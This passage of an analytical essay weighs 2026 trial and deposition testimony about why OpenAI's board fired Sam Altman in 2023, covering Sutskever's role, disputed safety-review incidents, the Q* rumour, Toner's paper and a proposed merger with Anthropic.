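Musk's lawyers used this secrecy against OpenAI in February 2026, when they asked the court to keep the review from the jury. They argued that OpenAI wanted to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine how independent or thorough the review was, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They also worried that jurors would defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

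Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had investigated it independently. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results. Her concern was that OpenAI could not rely on the investigation without "a mini-trial on the investigation itself", which she was unwilling to hold. She did not rule that the investigation was unsound.

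## Who began the effort, and whether it needed effective altruists

Sworn testimony suggests that the effort to fire Altman began with Sutskever. Toner said in her recorded deposition that a starting point was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns about Altman, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). If effective altruist beliefs had caused the firing, one would expect the effort to have started with Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to the movement.

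### Sutskever's long wait

Sutskever's deposition matches this. Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article saying he had been waiting until "the board dynamics would allow for Altman to be replaced". He confirmed it and explained that he had been waiting for a majority of the board to be "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but he objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not been feasible until the board changed. He told the jury much the same in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government.

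Sutskever was therefore considering Altman's removal by November 2022 at the latest, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman's chip venture, the developer conference and the paper by Toner that angered Altman all came later, so none of them can have first turned Sutskever against him. Murati had written down her complaints about Altman's management in September 2022. So at least two of Altman's most senior colleagues were unhappy with him before OpenAI was widely known.

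Toner and McCauley don't seem to have recruited Sutskever. He testified that he had rarely dealt with either of them in 2023 before they began discussing Altman, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. That autumn he expressed support, at least once, for removing Toner from the board. This would have been strange for a conspirator, because it risked losing a vote he would need. But he may have been humoring Altman to hide his intentions, since Toner has said that the directors were by then seriously discussing firing Altman.

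Toner and Sutskever have different reasons to distort what happened, which makes their agreement more convincing. Toner benefits from sharing responsibility for a decision that went badly. Sutskever gains nothing obvious by admitting that for a year he had wanted Altman removed, since he publicly regretted his part in the firing and still owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Still, Sutskever didn't act alone. He wrote his memo because the other three asked him for supporting material. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Murati, Toner and Sutskever all began documenting Altman's conduct. Toner had her own doubts by then and helped build the case. Sutskever made the first move, and he brought the authority of a co-founder who saw Altman at work far more often than a part-time director in Washington could.

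At the trial, Sutskever attributed his vote to how the company was run. He said an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" was not "conducive to reach any grand goal", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also complained that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

### What Mira Murati did

Murati had no vote, but the case against Altman depended heavily on her. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and he thought he had probably shown her the finished document. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

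Accounts differ on how willingly Murati helped the directors. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that she had written a private memo to Altman questioning his leadership and had shared her concerns with the board. She replied that the newspaper's sources were former directors who wanted a scapegoat. By her account in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the board asked her for feedback on Altman and she repeated what she had already told him. She said she had never supported the firing and had "fought the actions aggressively". She still worked for Altman when she wrote this, so she had good reason to play down her part. But the document from September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, supports her claim that she had criticized him directly.

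On 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she didn't want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner testified that Murati didn't seem to understand that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision". Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", and called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

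Murati actively supported Altman after the firing. At one meeting, she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to Hagey. She refused to put her name to the board's second statement. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return, which show that she had already rehired him. When the board replaced her with Shear, she told Altman she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this". Her signature was the first on the employees' letter, whose complaints included the board's decision to remove her as interim chief executive.

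Despite this reversal, Murati may not have changed her mind about Altman. She testified that the problems continued after he came back, and that he put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, also reported her saying that the firing had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted. She could have thought Altman was a bad manager, said so when the directors asked, and still been horrified when they fired him the next month with no plan for what would follow.

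Her latest account fits this. In June 2026, in her first major public appearance in about 18 months, she told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that, looking back, she thought she should have insisted on knowing more, on greater openness and on a sounder plan for the handover. When Chang asked whether she still trusted Altman, she avoided the question and talked about how few people make the important decisions in AI.

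None of these accounts connects Murati to effective altruism, and she is hard to fit into an effective altruist plot. She was the directors' main source, but she worked to reverse the firing almost as soon as it happened. Directors with an ideological motive could have used her complaints as a pretext without telling her, but then they would probably have chosen a different interim chief executive, since Murati hadn't agreed to defend the decision.

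### Four votes out of six

When Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023, the number of votes needed to fire Altman fell from five to four. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for this "sequence of rapid departures", though he couldn't remember exactly who had left or why. Four votes would also have been a majority of seven, so any two of the three departures would have been enough. The smaller board therefore explains why Sutskever could act in 2023 and not in 2022. It doesn't explain why the directors acted in November, since all three departures had happened by the summer.

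One possible starting point is Altman's attempt to remove Toner. The day after the two sides agreed on Altman's return, Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority. He could then have appointed friendly directors one after another until he controlled the board, the only body that could fire him. Gwern thought the board members had been unable to agree on new directors because they all understood this.

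Much depended on Sutskever. To remove Toner, Altman needed four of the six votes. He could presumably count on his own and Brockman's, and Sutskever had expressed support at least once, which left him one short. That is probably why it mattered so much whether McCauley really wanted Toner to go. With Toner gone, a majority of the remaining five would have been three, and Gwern's prediction works only if Sutskever was the third vote alongside Altman and Brockman. But Sutskever wanted Altman fired. If he had joined D'Angelo and McCauley, they could have removed Altman without Toner, so Altman may have been much further from controlling the board than he realized.

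Four of the six directors voted to fire Altman. If any one of them had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed. Toner and McCauley could therefore have blocked the firing, but their two votes were not enough to carry it out.

### Different people in the same seats

If two directors with no ties to effective altruism had held Toner's and McCauley's seats, Sutskever would still have wanted Altman gone, and Murati would still have had her screenshots. Sutskever said he was waiting for a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman, and a director can meet that description without having any views about AI risk. He would probably have approached the replacements too if they had been as independent as Toner and McCauley.

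Whether they would have agreed is much less certain. Zilis, who has no known connection to the movement, said she had shared the board's alarm about ChatGPT's release and had raised concerns about Altman internally. Yet after the firing she sent him a kind message saying she had "no idea what's going on" but cared about him as a person. She was no longer a director, and a friendly text doesn't show how she would have voted, but it suggests that someone could share some of the directors' complaints and still not want to fire him.

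Both replacements would also have had to vote yes. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both would is 49 percent. Directors talk to each other, so their votes wouldn't be independent, but one could easily have hesitated, since even WilmerHale did not think the board had to remove Altman. A director who shared Khosla's view that founders deserve a lot of leeway would probably have voted no.

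A different director in Toner's seat would also have changed the events. Toner co-wrote the paper that angered Altman as part of her AI policy job at a center that Open Philanthropy had paid to create. Someone from another background probably wouldn't have written it. Without it, Altman would not have had that reason to seek a director's removal, and the board would not have had one of its most serious examples of his alleged dishonesty. Effective altruism may have contributed indirectly in this way, even if nobody voted on effective altruist grounds.

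The movement may also have mattered because it brought in Toner, an outsider whose career didn't depend on Silicon Valley. A director chosen from among the chief executive's friends and investors would have had more to lose. But a retired judge or a university president might have been just as independent. This explanation fits McCauley less well, since she spent most of her career in technology.

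If Toner and McCauley had stayed but Sutskever had not been on their side, the firing almost certainly would not have happened that November. There would have been at most three votes to fire Altman, no memo, and perhaps no discussion. Both women had served under Altman for years without removing him, whatever they privately thought of him. Two part-time directors would have found it much harder to act against the chief executive if his own chief scientist had vouched for him.

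D'Angelo's vote mattered just as much to the count. If he had voted no, the vote would have tied and Altman would have kept his job. If he had instead left the board and nobody had replaced him, the other three who voted to fire Altman would have been a majority of the remaining five. The firing therefore needed the votes of Toner and McCauley, but also those of two men with no documented membership in the movement, one of whom seems to have started the effort.

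### Adam D'Angelo's part

D'Angelo's vote is the hardest of the four to explain, because he has said very little about it in public and most of the evidence comes from other people. He apparently asked for Sutskever's screenshots, though Sutskever couldn't remember D'Angelo's exact words or when he said them. D'Angelo may have wanted to see proof before he made up his mind. It is equally possible that he had already decided and wanted evidence to support his decision.

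D'Angelo also seems to have looked for a compromise sooner than the others. In one of his Sunday texts to Murati, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", presumably an arrangement of directors under which Altman could return, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". Altman wrote this in the middle of a negotiation, so it may not be fair to D'Angelo or the other directors. But D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat, and in March 2024 he and the rest of the new board unanimously endorsed Altman.

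D'Angelo may have still distrusted Altman but decided that OpenAI couldn't survive without him. He may also have been the least certain of the four directors from the beginning. Business interests could have influenced him too, since Quora's chatbot relied partly on OpenAI's technology, but that gave him at least as much reason to want OpenAI stable as to want it disrupted. Public evidence doesn't establish which of these explanations is right.

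It is unclear what persuaded D'Angelo to fire Altman, and this is the largest gap in the evidence about who wanted Altman gone and why. D'Angelo ran a technology company, had known the industry's founders for two decades and had no documented role in effective altruism. If the complaints about Altman's honesty persuaded him, his vote is the best evidence that they could persuade a director of any outlook. If Toner and McCauley persuaded him that the future of AI was at stake, their beliefs mattered far more than the number of directors with ties to effective altruism suggests.

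## Whether concern about safety was part of the reason

In several of the complaints about Altman's honesty, former colleagues say he gave false or incomplete accounts of which models and features had passed a safety review. But WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or OpenAI's finances. Both can be true, because a director can object to a false statement about a safety review without believing that the model was dangerous.

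The claim that the firing was "about safety" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is very different. It can mean that the directors feared a particular dangerous system, that they wanted OpenAI to develop AI more slowly, or that they thought a chief executive's honesty mattered more than usual because AI could do so much harm.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Most of the safety incidents involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI and Microsoft's joint review body. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up its procedures in 2021, agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, and used the procedures for several advanced models, including GPT-4. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, whose part-time members relied on managers to tell them what the DSB had decided.

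In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Of the safety incidents, this one best fits the board's public accusation, because Altman allegedly made a false statement to the directors themselves. But the account comes from insiders who spoke to the reporter Keach Hagey, and it doesn't rule out a careless mistake. The DSB's records could show whether his statement was false, but probably not whether he knew it was.

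The second incident took place in India, where Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 (in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald) that some employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the DSB's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft at first denied this.

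Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but Microsoft almost certainly did run the test in India. Semafor reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had tested its chatbot there without initially saying so. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it. The complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell the directors about the test, but it is unclear when he learned of it himself. If he found out late, he may have concealed little from them.

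Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That comparison has no bearing on whether OpenAI's directors knew what was happening in India.

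### What the lawyers had cleared

The third incident has the strongest testimony. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) also reports that she testified Altman had lied to her about safety standards.

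This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo dispute that Sutskever described in his memo and knew about only from Murati. Her testimony is better evidence than the memo because she took part in the conversation she described. But she could not know directly what Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in question, had told Altman. Altman might have invented the legal clearance, or heard a cautious answer from Kwon and passed it on as a yes.

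Accounts also differ on whether the model skipped the review. According to TokenFeed, Murati testified that she contacted Kwon and then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know. If Murati is right, OpenAI followed its procedure because she checked what Altman had told her.

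Molo used his version as a premise when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that if Altman had behaved as Molo described, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer considered AI safety a core part of OpenAI's mission. His opinion explains how a complaint can involve safety without being about a dangerous product, but it is not evidence of what Altman did.

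Toner also made a broader allegation on the TED AI Show in 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes were working or "what might need to change". Fortune reported that OpenAI replied by quoting WilmerHale's finding that concern about product safety had not caused the firing. This did not address Toner's allegation, which was that Altman had misinformed the directors about how the company checked its products, not that a product was unsafe.

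Her later testimony helps explain why she cared. She said that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety. She acknowledged some improvement at OpenAI, describing the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). If the tests are crude, it is even more important for directors to get an honest account of which tests the company ran and what the results were.

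These incidents therefore support the view that the board fired Altman over a lack of candor more directly than the view that it feared a particular model. Some fit the board's stated reason better than others. The board accused Altman of a lack of candor "in his communications with the board", but he allegedly made the statement about legal clearance to Murati, and the complaint about India is that he failed to mention something. Only the complaint about the three enhancements and Toner's broader allegation concern false statements to directors.

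### Q* and the letter

If the directors feared a particular system, the obvious candidate is Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"). It was the subject of a Reuters report on 22 November 2023 about researchers who had supposedly sent the board a letter warning of a dangerous discovery. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the letter was one of the developments that led to the firing.

RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), a reprint of the Reuters story, reported that Q* could solve certain math problems at about the level of a grade-school student. Researchers were excited because a math problem has one right answer, so a model that could solve such problems reliably might reason in a way that earlier chatbots could not. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough toward AGI.

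Reuters had not seen the letter, and the employees who supposedly wrote it did not respond to the agency's questions. Its sources didn't specify the danger the letter described. They also called the letter one factor in the firing, among a longer list of grievances that included worries about commercializing advances before understanding the consequences.

The sources were probably wrong about the letter. The Verge's source denied that the board had received it. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, based on several days of conversations with people close to OpenAI and its board, also reported that the directors had received neither the letter nor any other formal communication about Q*.

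Reuters had one apparent confirmation, a message from Murati to staff. According to The Verge's *A recent openai breakthrough on the path to agi has caused* (2023), Reuters initially reported that she had told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, said Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about and had not commented on their accuracy. Employees expecting bad news could easily have mistaken a warning about a story for an admission that it was true.

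Q* was real, and The Information reported that it had made some employees worry about whether OpenAI had the safeguards to commercialize such a model. The day before the board fired him, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room, for the fourth time in OpenAI's history, when "we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". He did not end the speculation when an interviewer later asked him about Q*. He talked about research progress in general "without commenting on any specific thing or project", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*.

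People found the story believable partly because a frightening discovery would explain why the directors acted so quickly. According to Platformer's sources, though, the directors hurried because once they knew they had a majority, they wanted to act before Altman found out and mobilized his supporters. That explanation also fits Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since long before the advance that Altman described at the summit.

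The rumor survived as a joke about Sutskever. On 24 November the investor Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?", and people who follow AI took to repeating the question, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever's long public silence and his resignation in May 2024 kept the joke going.

Sutskever's deposition contains good evidence that he hadn't seen a discovery that threatened humanity. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he agreed with Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". Such a discovery would surely have counted as an extreme circumstance. Three days after the board announced the firing, he also signed the employees' letter to keep OpenAI from collapsing, which would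 have been strange if he believed the company was close to building something catastrophic.

### Whether the directors wanted to slow down

There is more evidence for the claim that the directors wanted slower development. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialize AI and how to reduce the possible harm to the public. According to Fortune (2023), the disagreement came to a head at the developer conference on 6 November, eleven days before the firing. Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, a set of extracts from The Atlantic, describes Sutskever as believing that AGI was imminent and spending half his time on AI safety, after years of working mostly on making AI more capable.

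But two executives can argue about speed for months without one trying to get the other fired over it. The evidence that the disagreement involved the whole board is also weak. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* reports that Bloomberg attributed that claim to a single unnamed source.

The main evidence against the claim is a series of denials. Lightcap rejected some version of it in a memo, Shear in his first statement as interim chief executive, and Toner in posts on X. These denials are not fully independent, because Lightcap and Shear were presumably repeating what the directors had told them. Lightcap wrote after "multiple conversations with the board", according to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), and Shear said he had "checked on the reasoning" before taking the job. The directors had an incentive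 to deny wanting to slow down, because they were trying to keep staff and investors who would have hated the idea.

Because Shear denied only a "specific disagreement on safety," some readers inferred that there was a general one. That is possible, but he wrote the message at one in the morning after a day of emergency meetings and may not have chosen the word "specific" carefully. He also said the board's reasoning was "completely different from that," which is hard to reconcile with a general disagreement about safety.

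WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development is stronger evidence because its lawyers read the company's documents and interviewed the directors. If the directors had planned to slow OpenAI down, some of them would probably have mentioned it in an email or message. The lawyers might still have missed private messages.

The directors' actions after firing Altman also count against a plan to slow down. Murati, their first choice to replace him, ran OpenAI's product work. Shear, who replaced her, had favored slowing AI development, but his plan for his first 30 days did not include it. He promised to hire an independent investigator, talk to employees, partners, investors and customers, and reform the management team, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). None of these steps would have delayed a model or added a safety test. Shear was trying to keep employees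 from leaving, so he might have had other plans for later, but nobody has produced evidence of any.

Toner has consistently described the purpose differently. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reported that she told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". A director could want both to strengthen OpenAI and to slow it down, but there is little sign that the four directors had agreed to slow it down.

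### Honesty when the stakes are high

The best-supported claim is that some directors cared more about Altman's honesty because of what OpenAI was building. According to Silicon UK's summary of a report in The Information, Sutskever told employees soon after the firing that Altman's behavior had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI. Sutskever said this before the directors had much time to work out a defense, and he treated trust and the supervision of AI as parts of the same complaint.

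McCauley testified to a connection with safety. She said doubts were growing about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner (2023) denied wanting to slow OpenAI down, and wrote in the same posts that the directors' decisions "have always been driven by our commitment to OpenAI's mission". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so she was describing more than an ordinary dispute between a board and its chief executive.

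A simple calculation shows how the two concerns could combine. Suppose a director multiplies the chance that the chief executive will mislead her about something important by the harm that could follow, and thinks firing him is worth the upheaval if the result is above 10. If she puts the chance at 20 percent and the harm at 100 on an arbitrary scale, the result is 20 and she votes to fire him. If she is just as worried about AI but trusts him more, and puts the chance at 5 percent, the result is 5 and she votes to keep him. She also votes to keep him if she puts the chance at 20 percent but thinks the worst outcome is a business failure with a harm of 30, since the result is then 6.

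In this example, the director fires him only because she both distrusts him and fears what AI could do, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real reason. She would have kept him if she had been less worried about AI, which supports the EA reading, or if he had been honest, which supports the candor reading. Because both points are true, the same testimony has persuaded few people to change sides.

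If the director instead thought there was a 50 percent chance that he would mislead her, a harm of only 30 would still give a result of 15, and she would fire him without any special fear of AI. The directors' beliefs about AI may therefore have made little difference if they thought Altman's dishonesty was bad enough that a software company's board would also have fired him, but could have been decisive if they thought it was mild.

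A director also doesn't need to be an effective altruist to reach the higher estimate of harm, as Sutskever's case shows. Membership in the movement could have made Toner and McCauley more sensitive to a misleading answer about a safety review, but so could reading the documents that established the board.

People arguing about the firing often overlook this distinction. Taylor and Summers, defending Altman in The Economist in May 2024, wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern made it necessary to replace him. Their claim is broader than WilmerHale's published finding, which mentions product safety and the pace of development but not whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus accused them of attacking a straw man,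 because the old board had never claimed to be responding to an immediate danger. He was right that the board had never claimed this, but many other people had claimed it on the board's behalf.

### What would distinguish the motives

Records from before the firing would be the most useful evidence, because the directors wrote them before they had a decision to defend. If candor was their main concern, their notes from that autumn should be mostly about particular incidents and whether they could believe Altman again. The notes should also show that they took his silence about owning the OpenAI Startup Fund about as seriously as his statements about the DSB. The directors would probably have written more about what OpenAI was about to build or release, and what a new chief executive would do differently, if they were mainly worried about safety. What they told Murati and Shear when offering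 them the job would be almost as useful.

Testimony from the directors could also help. An interviewer could ask a director whether they would have voted to fire Altman if he had openly told the board that Microsoft had skipped a safety review and that he didn't mind. A yes would suggest a safety motive, because Altman would have been reckless but honest. The interviewer could then ask whether the same director would have fired a chief executive who followed every safety procedure but lied just as often about his colleagues and his finances. D'Angelo's answers would be especially valuable because he has no documented role in effective altruism and has said little about his vote.

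For now, the best substitute is the list of examples the directors have given. It includes some incidents about safety and others, such as the Startup Fund and what Altman said about McCauley, that are unrelated to the dangers of AI. This suggests the directors objected to being misled on any subject, but it doesn't show that the incidents unrelated to safety would have been enough alone to get him fired.

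The lawyers at the trial had little opportunity to find out whether concern about safety contributed to the firing, because Gonzalez Rogers had put existential risk off limits. The subject hardly came up in the depositions either. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. Sutskever's lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued over the question's relevance, and Sutskever never answered it.

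## Whether the directors favoured a rival company

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, got fuller answers when she asked Sutskever about Anthropic, the competitor that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Her questions concerned a suspicion, held by some since the firing, that Toner was more loyal to Anthropic, or to the effective altruists around it, than to OpenAI. People cite a paper in which Toner praised Anthropic, discussions the weekend after the firing about merging the two companies, and Toner's remark that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission.

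The charge that the directors favoured a rival company is more serious than the charge that they had an ideology. Directors owe a duty of loyalty to the organization they govern, so they must put its interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. A director who fired a chief executive to help a competitor would have broken that duty even if every complaint about the chief executive was true.

### Toner's paper

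In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper that Toner co-wrote. Most of it is about governments. It covers how policymakers can tell whether another country, or a company, means what it says about AI. It explores the use of "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if the sender doesn't follow through. For example, a government can publicly commit to testing its AI models, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or spend heavily on testing facilities from the start.

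The paper has case studies on military AI, governments' promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of large language models. OpenAI appears in the last of these. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks. The paper treats the card as an attempt to signal a commitment to safety, but a less successful one than Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Toner and her co-authors wrote that this decision showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they also criticized the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" in safety it may have set off.

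The passage clearly favors Anthropic on this point, and one of its authors was a director of OpenAI, though it doesn't tell OpenAI to copy Anthropic. The comparison is open to doubt, because Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait and did release Claude once ChatGPT was out.

Altman met Toner about the paper and then complained about it in an email to colleagues. The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) reported that he wrote that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this", and that even slight criticism by a director "carries a lot of weight". According to Futurism, the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating OpenAI over a data breach that had exposed users' personal information. A person familiar with the dispute told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Altman feared regulators would suspect deeper problems if they saw a director criticize the company.

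That was a reasonable worry for a chief executive, though the passage was about competition between AI companies, not users' data. Toner answered that she had written the paper for an academic audience. According to The Wall Street Journal, she also told the board that she hadn't expected the public to read it and wished she had phrased things better.

She emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions, but only after Altman had complained, according to BNN Bloomberg. If that email was the first they had heard of the paper, she had let the board find out afterward, as she later criticized Altman for doing with ChatGPT, though on a much smaller scale.

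Sutskever disapproved too. In his deposition he said he couldn't recall what the paper criticized but did recall that "it was praising Anthropic". He called it "a strange thing for her to do", and when Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a director of OpenAI, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He voted with Toner a few weeks later, so his criticism can't be explained by hostility toward her side. He evidently thought she had shown poor judgment about the paper but was right about Altman.

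The paper strongly suggests that Toner thought Anthropic had handled one release better than OpenAI had, but it is poor evidence that she was working for Anthropic's benefit. Someone with a secret allegiance would have had good reason not to publicly praise the company under her own name. OpenAI also knew when it appointed her that she wrote about AI policy for a living. A fairer criticism is that she could have raised the point with the board first, or left that case study to her co-authors.

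The paper had a large effect on the board because Altman responded by trying to remove Toner as a director. McCauley agreed under oath in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her view on whether Toner should leave, and that this was one of the incidents behind the firing.

### The call with Anthropic

On Monday 20 November, reports appeared that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies. In the first, *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, a person with direct knowledge told Palazzolo that the approach was part of an effort to get Amodei to replace Altman, and that he had quickly turned the job down because of his position at Anthropic. In Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), two people briefed on the matter said he had declined both the job and the merger.

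Sutskever gave a more detailed account under oath two years later. He said that on a board call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical difficulties, and the discussions ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever didn't know what the difficulties were.

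He was "very unhappy" about the proposal because he "really did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic". He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", or at least that "none were unsupportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. But he couldn't say for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger.

When the deposition became public, Toner disputed this part of it on social media. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, in which she called the account "false", said she had not arranged the call, and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. In the post, she did not deny that the call took place or say who arranged it.

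Toner's denial conflicts with Sutskever's testimony less than some coverage implied. Marketing AI Institute wrote that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, but he said he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Moments earlier, when Eddy asked whether any director had received outreach from Anthropic that November, Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive.

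Sutskever and Toner contradict each other about whether the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, but he was describing other people's attitudes two years after a chaotic weekend. He hated the idea, and could easily have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to listen for support. Toner knows better than he does what she wanted, though she had an obvious reason to deny wanting a merger. D'Angelo and McCauley could help settle the question, but neither seems to have spoken about it publicly.

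It is also unclear who made first contact. According to the news reports of November 2023, OpenAI's board approached Amodei, but Sutskever at one point said that "they reached out with a proposal", apparently meaning Anthropic. Both accounts could be partly right. The board may have asked Amodei to become chief executive, and he or someone else at Anthropic may have replied that he would come only if the companies merged.

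### A board looking for a chief executive

The simplest explanation for the call is that the board had just fired its chief executive and needed a new one. Amodei was an obvious candidate because he knew OpenAI, having held a senior role there until 2020, and now ran one of the few other companies that built similar models. He was unlikely to leave that job, so a merger might have been the only way to get him.

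The board's other inquiries fit this explanation. After Amodei declined, the directors approached Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI before settling on Shear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. Neither man would have been a natural choice for directors who mainly wanted to hand OpenAI to Anthropic.

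However, a merger is a much bigger step than hiring a chief executive. It would have put OpenAI's staff and technology under a competitor's leadership. The directors were apparently willing to discuss this within two days of the firing, before most employees had heard any explanation for it. Even if nobody was disloyal, considering a merger so soon was extraordinary.

AI safety beliefs could have made a merger more attractive, because combining two of the leading companies would have left one fewer competitor in the race that Toner's paper had criticized. But OpenAI's own charter also favours cooperation over racing. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Under the charter, OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI safely. Nobody was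 claiming in November 2023 that Anthropic was about to build AGI, so the commitment to stop competing didn't apply. Still, given the charter, a director could consider a merger with a competitor without being disloyal to OpenAI's mission.

Some online commentators went further, suggesting that the board had planned the merger all along and fired Altman because he would never have agreed to it. The main problem with this theory is that Sutskever, who seems to have begun the effort to remove Altman, opposed the merger as soon as he heard of it. The firing needed his vote, so the other directors would have had to hide the merger plan from him.

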